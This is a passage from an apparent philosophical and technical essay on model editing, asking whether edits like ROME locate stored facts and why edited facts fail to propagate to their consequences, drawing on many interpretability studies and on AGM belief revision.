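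Longer reasoning can also make an edit less effective. *CRANE* (2026) examines models that reason about images, in cases where the picture contradicts the new fact. The written reasoning typically describes the picture using pre-edit information, notes the conflict with the new fact, and then rejects the new fact. The clearest examples come from in-context edits, and a contradicting picture is an unusually strong prompt for the old answer, so the results don't show how often ROME or AlphaEdit edits would fail in the same way. They do suggest that the old information can return at each extra step, and the problem was worst on questions with several steps.

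## Whether changing a site shows the fact was stored there

The tests of consequences all start with a successful edit. For example, after ROME rewrites a layer, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, which naturally suggests that the layer stored the tower's location. If that inference is wrong, step 4 of the argument from failed consequences could be true simply because the fact was stored elsewhere, since we should expect ripples to fail when the edit is made in the wrong place.

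The inference runs together three claims about a site:

- Influence: changing the site changes the model's answer.
- Sufficiency: some change to the site alone is enough to produce the new answer.
- Content: in the unedited model, the site carries the fact and supplies it when the model recalls it.

A successful edit shows that the site influences the model's answer and that changing the site is enough to change the answer. It doesn't show that the site stored the fact before the edit. ROME's update can force $\hat W k_* = v_*$ whatever $W k_*$ was before, even if $W$ contained random numbers. The edit needs only a key that distinguishes the edited subject from others, and later layers that respond to the new value.

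### Where tracing points and where editing works

Hase, who led the 2021 study of entailed claims, later tested the inference directly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether edits work best in the layers where causal tracing finds the fact. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they restored the clean MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers at a time and recorded how much of the lost probability came back. They also made a ROME edit at each of nine layers, from the first to the last, and scored it by how much of the possible gain in probability it achieved:

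$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{\hat P(o_*) - P(o_*)}{1 - P(o_*)}$$

Here $P(o_*)$ is the probability of the new object before the edit and $\hat P(o_*)$ its probability afterwards.

If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, the rewrite score should be higher where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

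ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so a ceiling effect left very little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with MEMIT and with finetuning of one or five layers. They also varied the editing task to bring it closer to what tracing measures. One of their example facts is that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

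| Task | What the edit should achieve |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer, "Sweden", likely |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when noise corrupted the university's name |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" even more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely although noise corrupts the name |

Across these tasks and methods, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing. The result for fact erasure is the most surprising, because deleting a fact should depend on finding where it is stored.

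Success at a layer where tracing finds little is a problem for the inference because a test supports a claim only if it would probably have come out differently had the claim been false. Suppose that edits work 99% of the time in a layer that stores the fact and 96% of the time in a layer that doesn't. A successful edit then multiplies the odds that the layer stores the fact by 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03, which is almost no evidence at all. (The percentages are borrowed from ROME's average scores, which measure gains in probability and not success rates, so this is only an illustration.)

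Tracing has limits as evidence of where a fact is stored, since it alters activations and not weights. But if a fact were stored wherever ROME can edit it, nearly every layer would hold a copy of every fact, because ROME works at almost every layer. Hase and colleagues suggest instead that an edit to one layer can override what several other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They tested only GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, on short English prompts.

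Experiments that don't edit the model give better evidence about what a site stores. In one tracing run, Meng and colleagues held the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The result suggests that the middle MLP blocks contribute to recall in the unedited model, and that evidence would be just as strong if ROME had never worked.

### Edits through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. They start from activation patching, in which researchers record an activation while the model processes one prompt and insert it while the model processes another. A finer version replaces the activation along only one direction $v$. Let $k_A$ be an MLP block's key for "The Colosseum is in" and $k_B$ its key for "The Eiffel Tower is in". The patched key is:

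$$k' = k_B + (v^{T} k_A - v^{T} k_B)\,v$$

Now build $v$ from two perpendicular directions of length 1, so that $v = (u + q)/\sqrt{2}$:

- $u$ differs between the two prompts but can't affect the output, because $W u = 0$.
- $q$ can push the output towards "Rome", but it is equally active on both prompts, so the model doesn't use it to tell them apart.

Patching either direction alone would do nothing. Patching along $v$ changes the block's output by:

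$$W k' - W k_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(u^{T} k_A - u^{T} k_B)\, W q$$

The prompts differ along $u$, but the patch changes the answer through $q$, so it activates a pathway that was dormant in the unedited model. Directions like $u$ are easy to find because a key typically has four times as many entries as the block's output, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on that output.

Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind for factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along them changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when the part corresponding to $u$ was removed. Replacing the block's whole activation also made little difference, which is hard to explain if the block was supplying the city. They also showed that ROME edits in the middle layers are approximately equivalent to a closely related intervention on one direction. Each of these misleading patches, they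 showed, has a matching rank-one edit to the weights.

On a different task, where the model chooses which of two names completes a sentence, they found an effective direction even after replacing the block's weights with random ones, which can't have stored anything. These results don't prove that ROME always works through a dormant pathway, but we can't tell from an edit's success whether it did.

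In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found a similar problem with attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block. They began with the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads that best distinguished truthful answers from false ones when probed. A standard intervention on those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same intervention on random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the 16 heads were special.

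Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible intervention at each set of heads. With these interventions, random heads often did as well as the original 16, and both did about as well as an intervention on all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were just as effective on their own. The original 16 had seemed special mostly because the standard intervention was weak. The study tested truthfulness, which is a general tendency rather than a single fact, and it didn't edit MLP weights. But ROME also relies on an optimised search, for $v_*$, and a good enough search can make many sites look like the right one.

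### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues (2022) made a more specific claim about storage. They proposed that a few MLP neurons, usually two to five, hold each fact, and called these "knowledge neurons". Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, use "knowledge neuron thesis" for the broader view that models recall facts from MLP weights much as a memory returns a value for a key. They say ROME depends on a version of this thesis.

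Dai's method finds the neurons by raising one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value $\bar w$ and adding up how strongly the probability $P$ of the right answer responds along the way:

$$\alpha = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\gamma$$

Niu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, an older model that fills gaps in sentences, they looked for the neurons behind choices such as "those horses" over "that horses". They found one neuron for the plural and one for the singular. Setting the plural neuron to zero made "these" and "those" less likely, along with plural words not used in the search, such as "several". The method localised grammar about as sharply as it localised facts, and in the same upper layers.

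The plural neuron doesn't follow the grammatical rule exactly. Zeroing it also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. "Scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, so the neuron seems to reflect which words tend to appear together. Zeroing the neurons reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. Other researchers had found that editing facts through knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

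ROME does much better on the prompt it edits, so Niu and colleagues gave it two harder tests, symmetry and synonyms. In the symmetry test, after an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". In the synonym test, after an edit that made the model recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". On larger sets of facts, in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, at least 96% of edits succeeded on the original prompt, but the scores for symmetry and synonyms were much lower. ROME could also edit grammar, but these edits were narrow too. Making "the authors" take "is" had no effect on "the pilots".

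They conclude that MLP weights store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Someone who knows that dentists treat toothaches also knows that they treat tooth pain, but ROME changed the model's response to only one of these wordings. If the same mechanism produces both grammatical agreement and factual answers, there is also less reason to call what it stores knowledge of the world.

A defender can answer that the synonym test tests the edit. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a dentist for a toothache, for tooth pain and even for "odontalgia". The association that ROME wrote failed to generalise, but whatever training had stored may have covered all three terms. Training may also have stored three separate associations, which this test can't rule out. One of the symmetry failures is also doubtful. Rome could be the capital of two countries, so "Italy" is still a correct completion,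 whereas "Canada" after "Ottawa is the capital of" is a real failure.

The comparison with grammar isn't decisive, because one memory could hold both grammatical patterns and facts. It does raise a problem for calling the stored facts beliefs, since Stich counted rules of grammar as subdoxastic, meaning inaccessible to consciousness and largely isolated from beliefs. But a fact can share a mechanism with rules of grammar without being inaccessible or isolated from other beliefs.

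A defender can also argue that single neurons are the wrong thing to look at. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with features in two Gemma-2 models. Features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a longer list of numbers, few of which are nonzero at once. Removing the most active features cut the probability of the right answer by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the effect of removing knowledge neurons. The features were also more selective. Those associated with five chosen relations stayed largely inactive when the input contained no facts of those kinds, while the corresponding neurons remained active.

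This answers the complaint that knowledge neurons have weak and unselective effects, but it doesn't show that MLP weights store the facts. The most effective features came from the residual stream, which contains everything that attention and earlier layers have added. Chen and colleagues also measured selectivity for groups of facts, so a feature could respond to questions about official languages without encoding any particular country's official language.

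### Influence without content

A recent experiment gives a clear case of neurons that influence an answer without storing it. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied Dai's method to the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts. If these neurons stored facts, the method should have selected different ones for prompts about Paris and Jupiter.

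Setting the top-scoring neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, when it should have lowered it. The probability rose for 17 of the 20 prompts. Balogh explains that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the" and "and", so removing them lets through an answer that attention has already supplied. They score highly because the method measures influence, and a neuron can have a large influence by suppressing the answer.

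Balogh also tried to produce the answers to 160 factual prompts using only the contributions of the block's other neurons. The right word ranked in the top ten for 18 prompts, mostly those with highly predictable endings, such as "second" after "300,000 km per". For the prompt about the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd.

These results don't justify Balogh's inference that ROME, too, changes how a model routes information rather than the facts it stores. ROME edits middle layers and doesn't select neurons by Dai's method. Balogh found no comparable structure in any earlier layer of GPT-2 Small, and accepts that middle MLP blocks can promote the right answer. A model has usually done most of its recall by the last layer, so that layer is the least likely place to find stored facts. The study is good evidence that Dai's scores don't identify stored facts in the last layer of GPT-2 Small,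 a very small model, but it doesn't settle what was stored in the weights that ROME edits.

### Whether the old fact survives

If an edit overrides a fact without erasing it, the old answer should be recoverable. Holmov and colleagues recovered old answers with a trained mask. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, did it with no training and no information about the edit. They used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of size:

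$$\hat W = \sum_i s_i\, a_i b_i^{T}, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$$

An edit has to be strong to change the answer, so they expected to find it among the largest pieces, and they deleted those. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Deleting that piece alone brought back the original output for 87% of edits. Other models required more deletions. The best results for 310 ROME edits, deleting up to 15 pieces, were as follows, in percent:

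| Model | Pieces deleted | Original output restored | Edited answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 13 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

Recovering the original output is unsurprising in itself, because ROME adds $\Delta$ to $W$, and anyone who knew $\Delta$ could subtract it to get the original model back exactly, wherever the fact was stored. The new result is that the edit remains so distinct from the rest of the matrix that deleting a few large components usually removes it, as we would expect from an override.

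As with Holmov and colleagues' mask, the old answer could come from the rest of the edited matrix or from other layers. To tell which, researchers would also have to remove the rest of the matrix's contribution and check whether the old answer still appeared.

Xie and colleagues looked for the source of the old answer in edited models that had gone back to it after a prompt mentioned it. The new answer still ranked above the old one at the subject's name in the early layers, but the old answer entered later through particular attention heads. In Llama 3 with ROME edits, setting those heads to zero lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%.

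This suggests that the old answer came from outside the edited site, but the heads may have copied it from the prompt. Xie and colleagues argue that the heads' own weights encode the original knowledge, because parts of those weights translate into the old answer. But they chose those parts because each made the old answer more likely, and a head can output "Paris" without storing the fact that the Eiffel Tower is there.

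There is also a link between what survives and the failed ripples. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, measured how strongly GPT-J still favoured the old object after a ROME edit:

$$\text{retain score} = \frac{D_o - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $D_o$ is the model's raw score for the old object on the original prompt, before conversion to probabilities, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all tokens. On MQuAKE, edited models with higher retain scores gave the old answer to multi-step questions more often and the right answer less often. For chains with several edits, Zhang and colleagues summed the retain scores, so a high total may partly reflect the number of edits.

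Their other experiment avoids this problem. They added a term to the search for $v_*$ that lowers the old object's score whenever it ranks too high. With this change, both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J answered multi-step questions substantially better after editing. Suppressing the old answer to one question helped the models answer others that depend on it, so some ripples had failed because the old fact interfered.

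### Which readings this weakens

This evidence weakens the failed-inference reading most, because that reading assumes the edit changed the belief. If the old association is still in the network, and suppressing it produces more of the right consequences, then many edits did not fully change the belief, and an override explains the results better. Failed inference may still explain some cases, such as Shi's two-step questions that began with the edited fact, on which edited models did almost as well as unedited ones.

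The whole-model reading is largely unaffected. The ICLR blog post *A Philosophy of Model Editing* defends a version of it, arguing that a network "enacts" a fact through many transformations and that forgetting is closer to suppression than to deletion. The recovery of old answers fits this account and an override in a single layer equally well, and the post offers no experiment that could distinguish the two explanations.

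The retrieval-pathway reading also loses some support. The most obvious evidence that the edited site was a route to the fact is that editing it changed what the model recalled, and an edit could do that by opening a route the model had never used. The several-stores reading has the same problem when it assumes that the edited site held one of the copies. Either reading may still be right about the middle MLP blocks, but the evidence has to come from how the unedited model uses them. The success of the edit therefore doesn't establish even the modest conclusion of the argument from failed consequences, that the weights were only a route.

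## Whether consequences are derived or stored separately

Ripple tests assume that the unedited model derived the consequences of a fact from the fact itself. But people write that the Eiffel Tower is in France about as readily as they write that it is in Paris, and a model can learn each separately from text. If it did, its answer about the tower's country would not depend on the weights that supply the city, so editing those weights would not change that answer.

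### One question, two routes to the answer

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, call a memorised consequence of this kind a "factual shortcut". Their example is the question of which continent will host the next Olympic Games, for a model that has learned that the host is Japan. The model could derive the answer from two fact triples:

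$$(\text{next Games},\ \text{host country},\ \text{Japan}), \qquad (\text{Japan},\ \text{continent},\ \text{Asia})$$

It could also have learned a single triple that skips Japan:

$$(\text{next Games},\ \text{continent of the host country},\ \text{Asia})$$

Both routes lead to "Asia", so the question alone can't tell them apart. Changes to the model can.

| Change to the model | Answer if the model derives it | Answer if the model memorised it |
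|---|---|---|
| None | Asia | Asia |
| An edit makes France the host | Europe | Asia |
| An edit moves Japan to Africa | Africa | Asia |
| Researchers suppress "Japan" inside the model while it answers | "Asia" becomes less likely | Asia |

Ju and colleagues discuss only the edit to the host. Editing Japan's location to Africa is a useful check because it leaves the target fact alone. If the answer changes to "Africa", the model must have been using Japan as a step.

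The example shows that premise 1 of the argument from failed consequences is ambiguous. The premise requires that changing a belief changes what depends on it, but the dependence could be logical or causal. The continent depends logically on the host country whether the model derives the continent or has memorised it, but depends causally on the host only if the model derives it. If the premise means logical dependence, it is false of the model that memorised the answer, because an edit could completely replace that model's belief about the host and leave "Asia" unchanged. If it means causal dependence, that model's unchanged "Asia" doesn't support premise 3, because the answer never depended causally on the host.

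### Evidence that models memorise consequences

Memorised consequences should be most common where text often mentions the subject and the final answer together. Ju and colleagues took 3,000 chains of two to four facts from MQuAKE and, for more than two thirds of them, found at least one Wikipedia paragraph that contains both the subject and the final answer. Twitter and the United States appeared together 35,435 times, so a model could say which country Twitter's chief executive is a citizen of without knowing who that is.

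They then edited GPT-J and Llama 2, asked each question in three wordings, and looked for cases where the edited model got each individual fact right but still gave the old answer to the multi-step question. With ROME, this happened on at least one wording for 14.6% of chains in GPT-J and 24.1% in Llama 2. Among chains whose two ends appeared in the same paragraph more than ten times, the figures were 18.8% and 32.1%.

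These old answers don't prove that the model used a shortcut, though Ju and colleagues count every one as a shortcut. The edited model that still answered "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Picasso's country may have memorised an association between Picasso and Madrid, or it may have worked out that the country is Spain and then looked up the capital in weights that the edit missed. The link with shared paragraphs suggests that memorisation explains some of the cases, but doesn't show how many.

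They also tried to remove the shortcuts by using Dai's method for finding knowledge neurons and setting to zero those that most influenced each multi-step answer. In Llama 2 edited with ROME, the share of frequently linked chains with an old answer fell from 32.1% to 25.4%, but the share with a right answer rose only from 17.7% to 19.2%. Removing an old consequence apparently does little to help the model derive the new one.

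### How a model takes two steps in one pass

A model that answers without writing out its reasoning has to do both steps within its layers. In the Picasso question, the early layers would retrieve Spain at the position of Picasso's name. Attention would carry that result to the end of the question, and later layers would look up Spain's capital. Spain, the intermediate entity, never appears in the text and is represented only as part of a vector.

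Each layer has its own weights. If the weights that link the word "Spain" to Madrid are in layer 5, the model can't use them again once it has reached layer 17, so it needs another copy of the fact in a higher layer.

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* looks for this second lookup in GPT-J's 28 layers. The study converted the running vector at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. At the end of two-step questions, the signal for the intermediate entity peaked in layers 15 to 17, and the signal for the answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. When the question named the entity directly, the entity's signal did not peak before the answer's.

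A model may not use a signal it contains, so the study also altered the vector at the last token to stop it favouring the intermediate entity. Doing this in layers 17 to 19 made the right answer less likely, while doing the same with an unrelated word had no clear effect. A similar change to the MLP outputs in layers 17 to 21 lowered the answer's probability in those outputs. These experiments used the unedited model, so they don't rely on a successful edit to show where a fact was stored, which it can't do.

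Locate-and-edit methods usually change GPT-J somewhere in layers 3 to 8. If second steps draw on much deeper layers, an edit should work when the new fact comes first in the chain and fail when it comes second. The study tested this with PMET, a close relative of MEMIT, on about 300 questions of each kind. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| | Edited fact in the first step | Edited fact in the second step |
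|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 50.6 | 41.7 |
| Edited model, new facts | 64.3 | 2.9 |

Shi found the same asymmetry with other methods, as did He and colleagues. The edited model did better on first steps than the unedited model had done with its original facts, perhaps because the edit makes its new object unusually prominent. Whatever the reason, a state that supports a further inference this reliably does more than produce one word after a name.

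The study then added a second edit, to layers 16 to 20, using prompts that describe the edited subject through another fact. On MQuAKE questions where the edits came towards the end of the chain, accuracy without written reasoning rose from 6.5% to 33.4%, and the share of pre-edit answers fell from 42% to 24%.

The improvement required both editing deeper layers and using two-step prompts. On a smaller set of questions, the ordinary edit scored 15.9% and the two-stage edit scored 28.4%. The score was only 17.7% when the second stage edited the deeper layers with ordinary prompts, and 15.1% when it edited the early layers with two-step prompts. The new fact has to be stored in the right layers, and the model has to be able to retrieve it from the kind of vector that a two-step question produces there.

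The improvement is weaker evidence than the experiments on the unedited model, because the second edit uses prompts much like the test questions and a good enough edit can insert a fact where none was stored. Together, though, the results favour the view that the model stores the fact in several places, with early layers supplying Madrid when the question contains the word "Spain" and later layers supplying it when Spain is only an intermediate result. If so, an edit that misses the later layers changes only part of what might count as the model's belief.

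### Whether the steps follow the order of the layers

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute that models work through a chain from lower layers to higher ones. They took vectors from GPT-J and Llama 3 as the models processed MQuAKE questions, inserted each vector into an unrelated prompt, and checked which entities the model then named. They used only questions that the model answered correctly, along with all the single facts behind them. The average earliest layer at which each entity appeared was:

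| Model and question | First intermediate entity, at the subject's name | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two steps | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J, three steps | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J, four steps | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3, two steps | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3, three steps | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3, four steps | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On four-step questions in Llama 3, the answer appeared before the first entity the model would need to derive it. The table doesn't show this reversal for GPT-J, although at the last token of its four-step questions, the answer did appear before any of the intermediate entities. Only 42 four-step questions met the conditions for GPT-J.

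Liu and colleagues propose that the early MLP layers recall many associated things at once, at several points in the question, and that attention in later layers picks out the answer. On this view, the apparently orderly chain is only the most probable path through this recall.

An entity that researchers can read off a vector may have no effect on the answer. A question about a continent has only a handful of possible answers, so "Asia" might appear early because of the word "continent" alone. When Liu and colleagues corrupted the early vectors near the end of the question, the right answer became less likely in GPT-J, and more so for longer chains. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3, which is the better model and showed the clearest reversal.

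If they are right, the deeper-layer explanation still holds for two-step questions, the kind used in the experiments on GPT-J's deeper layers, because they found no reversal there. For longer chains, the explanation is incomplete. An old answer could appear in the early layers without the model having found the intermediate entities, much as a memorised consequence would, and editing deeper layers might not remove that answer.

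The early layers are also the ones that locate-and-edit methods change. An old answer to a long question might therefore come from the edited weight matrix itself, as in the worked example of ROME. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that editing methods should derive their keys from more than the subject's name.

### Gradients and the spread of an edit

There is a way to estimate whether two facts share weights without deciding which layers matter. The gradient of an answer's probability gives, for every weight in the model, how much the probability would change if that weight rose slightly. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compared the gradients of a target fact $x$ and a related fact $y$:

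$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

Here $q$ is a question, $a$ its answer and $\theta$ the model's weights. The measure makes sense because a small step of size $\eta$ along the first gradient changes the second probability by approximately

$$\Delta P(a_y \mid q_y) \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x) \cdot \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)$$

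If the gradients point the same way, the two probabilities rise and fall together. If the gradients are at right angles, a small change to one probability leaves the other unchanged. ROME and MEMIT don't take small steps of this kind, so experiments are needed to show whether the measure predicts anything about them.

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 with two editing methods and tested the results on RippleEdits. For facts that should change, similarity correlated strongly with success, with a coefficient as high as 0.85. For facts that should stay the same, similarity did not correlate significantly with how far the answer's probability moved. The data fall into two clusters, successes and failures, so the high coefficient may reflect the gap between the clusters more than a steady relationship within them.

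We would expect this correlation if models store many consequences separately, but there are other possible explanations. A consequence that the model derives from a second, deeper copy of the fact would also have a different gradient from the fact in its direct form. Qin and colleagues also point out that they haven't shown the correlation to be causal.

An edit seems to spread to whatever shares its weights, including the negation of the new fact, so high gradient similarity isn't a sign of inference. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients of the original and negated statements were very similar. When asked what language DiCaprio speaks, edited models tended to answer "Syria", and the gradient for that wrong answer was closer to the edit's than the gradient for "Arabic"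 was. With Baichuan, a model trained in Chinese and English, edits in one language mostly failed to carry over to the other, and the gradient similarities were close to zero.

### Facts that nobody edited

If these failures come from how transformers store facts, similar failures should occur with facts that models learn in ordinary training. The best-known example is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) reviews later work that traces many of these failures to the order in which the training text states the fact, rather than to a general inability to reason.

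A fact learned from text in one direction also works in that direction only, which weakens Chalmers's complaint that edits have this limitation. If the limitation meant that an edited fact wasn't a belief, many trained facts wouldn't be beliefs either. The limitation also helps to explain why the edit left "the famous tower in Paris" unchanged, since people write about the tower in both orders and a model could learn each order separately.

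Two-step questions show a similar gap. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) examines transformers trained on invented facts and two-step questions about them until long after they had memorised the data. They stored the facts in their lower layers, and stored a second copy in their upper layers only of facts that had served as second steps in training, since nothing in training rewarded copying the others.

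Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 invented facts. They built its two-step training questions from 95% of the facts and presented the other 5% only singly. The model eventually got somewhat better at using the 5% as first steps, but its accuracy was near chance when they were second steps, even though it could recall the facts themselves. Edited facts show the same pattern, but this model had not been edited.

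The failure came from the network's architecture. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, the model could use the same weights twice. On real facts from Wikidata, a model with shared layers answered 79% of questions for which it had learned only the second fact in isolation. It seems wrong to say that a model lacked a belief because it had no second copy of it, but would have had the belief if its layers had shared weights.

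A second copy of a fact may still not be enough. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, a 2026 study of GPT-2-like models, found that training a model on single facts at the position of the second step didn't by itself let the model combine them. The facts also had to share a representation with facts the model had already learned to combine. That fits the weak result from editing GPT-J's deeper layers with ordinary prompts. All these models are small and their facts are artificial, and *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) warns that large language models probably work differently.

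Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, worked with larger models that had already learned from ordinary text. They finetuned OLMo, which has seven billion parameters, on invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". "Japanese" then moved up the model's ranking of answers to the question of which language people speak in John Doe's city. (A better rank is an easier test than a correct answer.) They divide the work among three groups of components:

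- informative components, whose changed weights store the new fact;
- upstream components, which turn the prompt into a query for that fact;
- downstream components, which turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese".

To identify the informative components, they estimated what would happen if a single component $C$ of the original model received its finetuned weights $W'_C$:

$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R$$

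Here $R$ measures how strongly the model favours the right consequence. When the new fact was the first step, MLP blocks in the early and middle layers scored highest, at the person's name. When it was the second step, late MLP blocks scored highest, at the last token. Finetuning only the early layers produced consequences only when the new fact was the first step, and finetuning only the late layers produced them only when it was the second. Ordinary finetuning therefore writes a fact in both places, while ROME and MEMIT normally write it only in the earlier one.

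Feng and colleagues also argue that a model learns the upstream and downstream components separately from any particular fact, by training on consequences of facts it already knows. They tested this by changing the order of the data in further training. When all the consequences came before the facts, the model didn't learn to derive consequences of that kind from new facts.

So two models could store a fact in the same way, but only one might be able to derive what follows from it. A functionalist can accept that, since the effects of a belief always depend on the rest of the mind. But the argument from failed consequences requires evidence about the edited site alone, and a failed consequence is evidence about the site combined with the components around it.

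New facts can also fail to combine with each other. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) finetuned models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. Many MQuAKE questions require combining several edited facts, so some failures on them may have little to do with locate-and-edit methods. Even among facts from the original training, *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which help a model infer new ones, from "inert" facts, which it can recall but doesn't generalise from in a given task.

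### Recent models without written reasoning

Questions whose answers current models might have memorised are a poor test of whether the models can derive consequences in a single pass. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, therefore used questions that nobody is likely to have written down, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer immediately. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%.

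The two newer models first received a string of numbers from 1 to 300, which adds no information but gives the network more tokens to compute with. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4 scored 17%. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt suppressed it indirectly, and he says there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning raised its score.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built questions from chains of Wikidata facts, leaving out chains that directly linked entities meant to be more than one step apart. They tested large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning switched off, and counted only chains in which the model knew every fact. The models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions from memory, and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps. When the prompt stated the facts using invented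 names, the models answered every two-step question correctly.

These models are far larger than the ones in most editing experiments. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did little better than guessing on a very simple two-step question, even with all the facts in the prompt. Llama 3 and Qwen3, which Shi edited, are about that size, although their makers trained them on much more text.

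A strong current model can derive some consequences that it can't have memorised, but it misses many others even though it knows both facts needed to derive them. A fair test of an edited fact would therefore compare it with unedited facts in the same position in the reasoning chain, using questions whose answers the model hasn't memorised.

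## What a rational believer would change

Anyone who writes a ripple test has to decide which facts should follow from the edit, and so what counts as a failure. Premise 1 of the argument from failed consequences depends on the same decision, because it requires that changing a belief changes what depends on it. Philosophers have two well-developed theories of how a rational believer responds to new information, one for beliefs that a person either holds or doesn't and one for degrees of belief.

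### Revising beliefs that are all or nothing

The dominant theory of the first kind is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM represents a believer by a set of sentences $K$ that already contains everything that follows from its members. To revise $K$ by a new sentence $q$, the believer first removes the negation of $q$, giving up as little else as possible, and then adds $q$ and its consequences:

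$$K * q = (K \div \neg q) + q$$

Suppose a woman believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that Paris is in France, that Rome is in Italy, and that no building stands in two cities or two countries. She then learns $q$, that the tower is in Rome. This conflicts both with her belief that the tower is in Paris and with her belief that it is in France. She could restore consistency by giving up both beliefs, or by still believing that the tower is in France and concluding that Rome is in France rather than Italy.

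AGM theorists choose between such options by ranking beliefs according to "epistemic entrenchment". The believer gives up the least entrenched beliefs, which are those that explain least and carry least information. Far more depends on which country Rome is in than on where one building stands, so she should conclude that the tower is in Italy. Getting the expected answer to even this simple ripple question therefore takes both logic and a ranking of beliefs.

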